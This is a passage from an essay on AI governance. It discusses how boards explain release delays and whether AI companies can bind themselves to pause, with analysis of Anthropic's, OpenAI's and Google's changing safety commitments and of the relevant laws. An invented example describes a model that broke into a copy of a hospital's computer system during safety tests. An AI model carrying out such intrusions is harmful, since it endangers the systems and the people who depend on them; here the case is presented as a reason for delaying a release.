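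*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates how often members recommended the right policy between 1970 and 2008. Publication reduced dissent on average but improved recommendations overall, because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their own policy biases. Secrecy worked better during booms, and publication worked better during recessions. These estimates depend on a model of what each member knew and wanted, so they are less direct than a count of questions or objections.

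A public rationale, unlike a transcript, gives the board's reasons without revealing who raised which doubt. A board can keep its discussion private but tell directors from the start that it will publish its reasons and the number of votes on each side, which should encourage them to prepare. Delaying the discussion's release for years would not fully protect candour, since the Fed's members changed their behaviour despite a five-year delay. A company also cannot guarantee that the discussion will stay private. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's internal messages and Sutskever's memo public.

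Central bankers also disagree about how much to reveal about future decisions. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Warsh's gamble* that in June 2026 the Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, sharply shortened its post-meeting statement and removed guidance about the next interest-rate moves. Warsh thinks markets had come to depend too much on such guidance, while analysts warn that saying less could cause wilder price swings. A board that announces a delay has a similar choice. If it promises an exact release date, staff and investors will plan around it and may treat an extension as a broken promise, but if it gives no guidance, they will guess at the date.

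### What a board may be unable to publish

Lawyers often advise companies to say as little as possible, while the people who manage a company's public response usually want quick and full disclosure. *How to tell the crisis* describes well-established tensions between the two groups.

The lawyers' caution is most reasonable when the decision concerns a person. If directors publicly accuse a chief executive of lying, he may sue them for defamation. American law makes such a case hard for a public figure to win, because he has to prove that the accusation was false and that the directors knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. Directors are therefore safest if they describe incidents that they witnessed or checked. But even a lawsuit that fails is expensive and may force them to hand over private messages.

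Confidentiality also limits what they can say. They may have promised anonymity to employees who complained, and a severance agreement may forbid the company to criticise the person leaving. If they publish their lawyers' advice, they may lose the right to keep related advice out of court. A listed American company must report a chief executive's departure within four business days, but it does not have to give the reason.

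Readers inside the company can often tell who supplied a story even without a name, so the board should ask each witness before the vote what it may publish. If the main witness refuses permission, directors can look for other evidence or reconsider whether they can defend the decision.

Publicly explaining a decision about a model carries little risk of defamation but may create a security problem. A detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system could help someone repeat the attack. The board can publish how often the model succeeded and how serious the damage could have been, keep the method secret, and ask an outside laboratory to confirm the result.

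Opponents can also attack any specific reason. When Thiokol's engineers proposed a temperature limit before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers could point to a warmer flight that also had a damaged seal. Each extra reason gives critics another target. If each reason has an independent 90% chance of surviving scrutiny, the chance that all of them survive is 81% for two reasons (0.9²) and 59% for five (0.9⁵). A board is better off publishing its two strongest reasons than every grievance it has, if those two justify the decision by themselves.

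### A one-page example

Suppose that an AI company's board has decided to delay a model called K. The company, the model and the figures here are invented. The rationale might read:

> On 3 March the board voted five to two to delay releasing K by at least 30 days. In our safety tests, K broke into a copy of a hospital's computer system in 6 of 40 attempts. Our current model never succeeded. Our safety team found this during a routine check, and an outside laboratory repeated the test with a similar result. The test may overstate the danger, because it gave K more time than most customers would. We are withholding the method until the software's maker has fixed the flaw. Our charter gives the board the final decision on releases. The chief executive argued against this delay but has agreed to carry it out. We considered releasing K to selected customers, but we could not monitor their use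 closely enough. We also considered relying on our existing filter, but it missed two of the six attacks. We will release K once the outside laboratory finds that a new filter stops at least 99 of 100 attacks, or shows that our original finding was wrong. We will publish the laboratory's results by 2 April, even if we need more time. A competitor's release will not change these conditions. We expect the delay to cost about $40 million in sales. It does not affect the employee share sale planned for May. The chair of our safety committee will answer employees' questions in person at noon today and every Thursday until the delay ends.

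Research supports some parts of this page better than others.

| Part of the rationale | Basis |
|---|---|
| A specific finding | Experiments in which detailed reasons made decisions seem fairer |
| How the danger came to light | Experiments on trust, with modest effects |
| The divided vote, the test's weakness and the cost | Indirect: experiments on disclosing bad news first |
| The board's authority | Sensible practice |
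| The alternatives rejected | Indirect: excuses seem to work by showing that nothing else was feasible |
| What would end the delay | Sensible practice |
| The share sale | Sensible practice, based largely on OpenAI's experience in 2023 |
| Questions answered in person | Some support: detail and sensitivity counted for more in spoken explanations than in written ones |

The conditions for ending the delay are worth including, even though there is no direct evidence that they help. They make it easier to see why the delay ended. They also let anyone who thinks the finding is wrong know what evidence would change the decision, so critics can try to provide it, which is more useful than signing a letter.

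Before voting, the directors can show the draft to someone the decision would hurt and ask for the most damaging reply. For a delayed release, this could be the executive in charge of the launch, who probably already knows about the test. Before a dismissal, the board can at least show the draft to the person it wants as interim chief executive. Emmett Shear asked OpenAI's directors for evidence only after he had taken the job. By then they had announced their decision and could no longer strengthen the case for it in private.

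## Can a company bind itself in advance?

The rationale for model K states in advance what would end a delay. A company can also promise, before it has built a dangerous model, to stop under specified conditions. The promise becomes a precommitment if it makes backing out later harder or impossible. Several AI companies have made such promises, and some have since withdrawn them.

### Why a sensible plan can fail on the day

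Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the basic difficulty in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the government will prefer to protect them. Builders can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best today is no longer the best choice when it has to be carried out, even though nobody has learned anything new.

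An AI laboratory can face the same problem. Suppose it promises to pause next year if its next model fails a safety test, and it expects the model to fail. In this invented example, the laboratory gains $6 billion this year if people believe the promise, because cautious researchers join and regulators trust it. Next year, a pause will cost $10 billion in lost sales and prevent harm that its leaders value at $7 billion.

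| | Seen from this year | Seen from next year |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause, and do so | 6 + 7 − 10 = 3 | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| Make no promise, and continue | 0 | 0 |

This year the leaders prefer to promise a pause and then carry it out. Next year they will already have the payoff of 6 that comes from being believed, so they will prefer to continue. Outsiders who can work this out won't believe the promise, so the laboratory never gets the 6.

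With a penalty of 5 for breaking the promise, the laboratory would pause when the time came, because pausing would mean a net loss of 3 and continuing a loss of 5. People could therefore rely on the promise, which would leave the laboratory 3 better off than if it had stayed free to choose.

### Making a promise costly to break

One solution is to let somebody else decide. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff showed that a government tempted to allow inflation can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Similarly, a safety committee that gave every harm one and a half times the weight the leaders give it would value the harm in the example at 10.5 and choose to pause. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's trust are partly delegations of this kind. But Rogoff also found that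 the banker should not care only about inflation, because such a banker responds badly to other shocks. In the same way, a committee that gave every harm triple weight would accept a pause costing 10 to prevent harm the leaders value at 4.

In Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the government can overrule the central banker, but only by accepting a loss. The banker therefore acts independently in ordinary times and gives way in a severe crisis, just enough to avoid being overruled. A company can get similar flexibility from an escape clause, a stated condition under which it may set its commitment aside. In the example, the laboratory can escape its commitment by accepting the penalty of 5. If the model turned out to be nearly harmless, so that a pause would prevent harm worth only 1, the laboratory would sensibly accept the penalty and continue. But it would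 also do so if a rival's launch meant it would lose 15 by pausing instead of 10, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

The penalty can also come from public opinion. James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders make threats more believable by issuing them publicly, because voters punish leaders who back down. Michael Tomz tested the idea in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by asking Americans to judge a president's response to one country invading another. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president threatened to intervene and then backed down than when he stayed out from the start. In a later experiment, *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president lost less support if he said new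 information had changed his mind.

These people were judging an imaginary president. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied real crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and concluded that such punishment rarely matters. Leaders avoid clear threats to keep their options open, and the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches earlier words. If AI companies behave similarly, their promises will tend to be vague, and breaking one will do them little harm when people like the result.

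A contract gives somebody outside the company the right to enforce a promise. For instance, a company could deposit money with an independent body and lose the deposit if it trained a model past an agreed limit without the agreed safeguards. Sharma suggests that business customers negotiate for notice of changes to a supplier's promised protections and for a way to leave. However, both sides can usually agree to cancel a contract, and a customer waiting for a new model has little reason to insist on a delay.

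### Who holds the rope?

Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Jon Elster made this a famous example of self-commitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and applied it to constitutions as well as individuals. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he largely withdrew the comparison with constitutions. He argued that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as their opponents or successors, and that a society has no separate crew to keep it bound.

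A board that adopts a policy on pausing may likewise be trying to bind its managers, later directors or competitors. This can be useful, since a chief executive who is reluctant to pause may be the person who needs binding. But it works only if the people bound by the policy cannot release themselves from it. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive proposes changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so the directors can remove a promise they no longer want to keep.

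### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop training more capable models, or to delay releasing them, whenever it could not put in place the safety measures their abilities required. It also set triggers, observable conditions that require a stated action. It would test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, so that training could stop in time.

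Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". It could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments and, as far as possible, making its case publicly. It rejected the argument that dangerous models were acceptable because competitors' models were already dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's interest in such policies, called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

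In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the preset tests with a requirement to argue, from all the available evidence, that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Using this escape clause therefore carried a penalty, as it should under Lohmann's model, but the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards for a reason it had ruled out in 2023.

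On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise altogether. The table compares three versions, the last being the July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay | How competitors affect this |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever it could not meet its own required safeguards | Only in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | If a model in training needed stronger security than Anthropic had | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer lacked equivalent ones |
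| July 2026 | If it had a clear lead but no strong argument that its model was safe, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards and it had not matched them | The commitments depend on them; otherwise Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" |

The commitments in the last row cover only very advanced models. A model qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In July Anthropic decided that steady overall progress would not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

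### Was there new evidence?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but the company was still unsure how dangerous they were after a large laboratory trial, and more powerful models were available before such trials finished. Second, federal policy had turned towards growth and competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it would need later, such as security against the most capable states.

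Anthropic also argued that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the earlier example, if competitors carried on, a pause might prevent a harm of only 2 instead of 7, while the laboratory would still give up 10.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, made a further argument against rigid promises. Under the old policy, he wrote, the company would constantly have had to argue that its models were below the thresholds, or that its safeguards were adequate, to avoid dire consequences. He argued that without that penalty, it is easier to report risks honestly. He also said that a voluntary pause had never been a core aim, and he wished the original policy had sounded less like a promise of one. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president,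 Daniela Amodei, so he has a large personal stake in the company.

Critics answered Karnofsky on the forum LessWrong. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, and that a company has not committed itself to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the change as more flexible than being tied to the mast. Critics also worried about other companies' promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

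The tests turned out to be ambiguous, which was new evidence and a good reason to redesign the triggers. The argument about competitors explains the change less well, because Anthropic had considered and rejected it in 2023. To that extent, the rewrite looks like time inconsistency. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic's current models posed a high risk, so the company was not escaping an immediate pause. But he wrote that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the most demanding thresholds within two years. Anthropic could have kept the promise and relied on an escape clause if it crossed them, and Karnofsky conceded that this would not obviously have been wrong.

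Breaking the promise seems to have done Anthropic little harm. Two days later it refused the Pentagon's demands and won wide public support, and nine months later it held a record share sale. This fits Snyder and Borghard's view that people care more about the substance of a policy than its consistency. However, nobody knows how many cautious researchers decided to work elsewhere.

### Did the promise do any good?

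The old policy did change Anthropic's behaviour when following it was a moderate burden. In May 2025 the company could no longer show that its latest model would give little help to novices making biological or chemical weapons, so it introduced stronger filters and security without waiting for proof of danger. Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic better at blocking attempts to get round its safeguards. But that same month Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that theft by the few employees capable of it would not add much to the risk.

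Anthropic now publishes goals that it does not treat as binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of them almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds weaknesses in its filters at least as well as hundreds of outside testers. This is some evidence that a company will work towards a public target even if there is no penalty for missing it. But Anthropic could meet this goal without holding back a product, so its success is only weak evidence that a nonbinding promise to pause would work.

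The company also slowed its training in autumn 2026 without a binding promise to do so, which supports Karnofsky's claim that flexibility does not rule out caution. But its chief executive favoured slowing down, and a precommitment is most useful when the people in charge would rather continue.

Amodei has since made a broader promise. At the stock market listing on 19 November he said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. Neither this statement nor his promise to extend the current delay if safety progress falls short defines a trigger or names an outside judge. An investor who sued over such a statement would probably struggle, because American courts tend to treat vague assurances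 as sales talk.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made an unusual promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with a leading project and help it instead, if OpenAI trusts that project. This condition answers the objection that a careful company that stops will only help careless ones. But OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how close they are to building AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. A company with investors, customers and thousands of staff would find it very hard to keep such a promise without a plan. The 2025 restructuring agreements give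 the promise some legal support by requiring OpenAI to adopt the charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it had prepared to keep it.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

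These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than a general right to match competitors. OpenAI reasons, much as Anthropic does, that strict safeguards achieve less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. However, OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. If every company adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards in turn.

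In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the change by saying that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Human Rights Watch said the change showed why voluntary principles were no substitute for binding law.

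The pledge had lasted more than six years, longer than any of Anthropic's versions, but the employees who won it had no formal power to keep it in force. Google had made an even vaguer promise in the prospectus for its 2004 share listing, which featured the motto "Don't Be Evil". ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out that the motto was not legally binding.

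### What the law can enforce

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made it illegal for large developers to break their own published safety frameworks. The state's Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, so the bad publicity might hurt more than the fine.

Under SB 53, a company can still change its framework, as long as it publishes any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law therefore enforces a company's current promises and makes public any retreat from them, but it does not make the company keep promises it has since dropped.

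Penalties for breaking a promise also give companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability, and it mostly covers models in use outside the company. OpenAI could therefore break its stronger voluntary promises without necessarily breaking the framework that exposes it to penalties. Anthropic also uses separate documents for its legal duties. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by specifying what a framework must at least contain, such as a condition for halting training.

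The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Under the code, a company continues to develop or sell a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. One of Karnofsky's critics cited this rule to dispute his claim that regulation had not come close to requiring pauses. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so how much the rule constrains it depends largely on how strictly regulators examine those criteria.

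Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The threat should influence a company most when it wants to sell a model in Europe, and may do less to stop a training run in the United States.

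A law also binds competitors, so it can answer the objection that a company achieves little by pausing alone. Amodei wants American legislation to cover risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and the overall pace of development. Elster's warning applies here, since a leading company may welcome rules that mainly slow others. Legislators could check for this by asking whether a proposed rule would have delayed the company's most recent model, and for how long.

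### Paying for a pause

Even a legally binding promise is hard to keep if a pause would ruin the company. Fortune reported that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026. At its third-quarter revenue rate, the company would need about 13 years to take in that much.

These contracts are also precommitments, but they make pausing harder. Anthropic will owe much of the money whether or not it is training a new model, just as the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain need protection once people have built them. Suppose that such bills raise the cost of the laboratory's pause from 10 to 14. The net cost of pausing is then 7, so a penalty of 5 no longer deters the laboratory from breaking its promise.

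A short pause would cost less than the total. Anthropic will pay that total over years, and much of the computing power serves existing customers, who would keep paying. The company also raised $81.3 billion in its share sale and another $26 billion privately. Amodei said this strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing. Investors did not punish the company for its six-week delay.

A longer pause could be received very differently. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to exert pressure. Anthropic's employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion at the time of the listing, so many of them would also lose money if the price fell. Yet the company's July 2026 scaling policy no longer includes the 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

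As a practical substitute, Sharma proposes that the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The officer would work out which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe its customers, and how the delay would affect its cash, profit forecasts and pay. Sharma describes the 90 days as a stress test, not a standard length for every pause.

A hypothetical company has $60 billion in cash. Each quarter it takes in $17 billion from its existing models and spends $22 billion on computing and $5 billion on everything else. It loses $10 billion a quarter, so its cash would last six quarters without a new model. But if its lenders can demand repayment of $55 billion when it misses a revenue target, delaying a launch by one quarter could bankrupt it. The directors would need to know about that loan term before deciding whether the company could afford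 to halt a launch.

The exercise also shows how a company could reduce the cost of pausing. It can negotiate the right to postpone computing payments or resell capacity it does not need, avoid promising customers a fixed launch date, and stop tying executives' bonuses to one. If such changes cut the cost of the laboratory's pause from 14 to 11, the net cost falls to 4, which is below the penalty of 5, so the penalty is enough again. Suppliers are much more likely to agree to flexible terms before the company has signed, so a board should ask for the 90-day model before it approves a large computing contract as well as before each launch.
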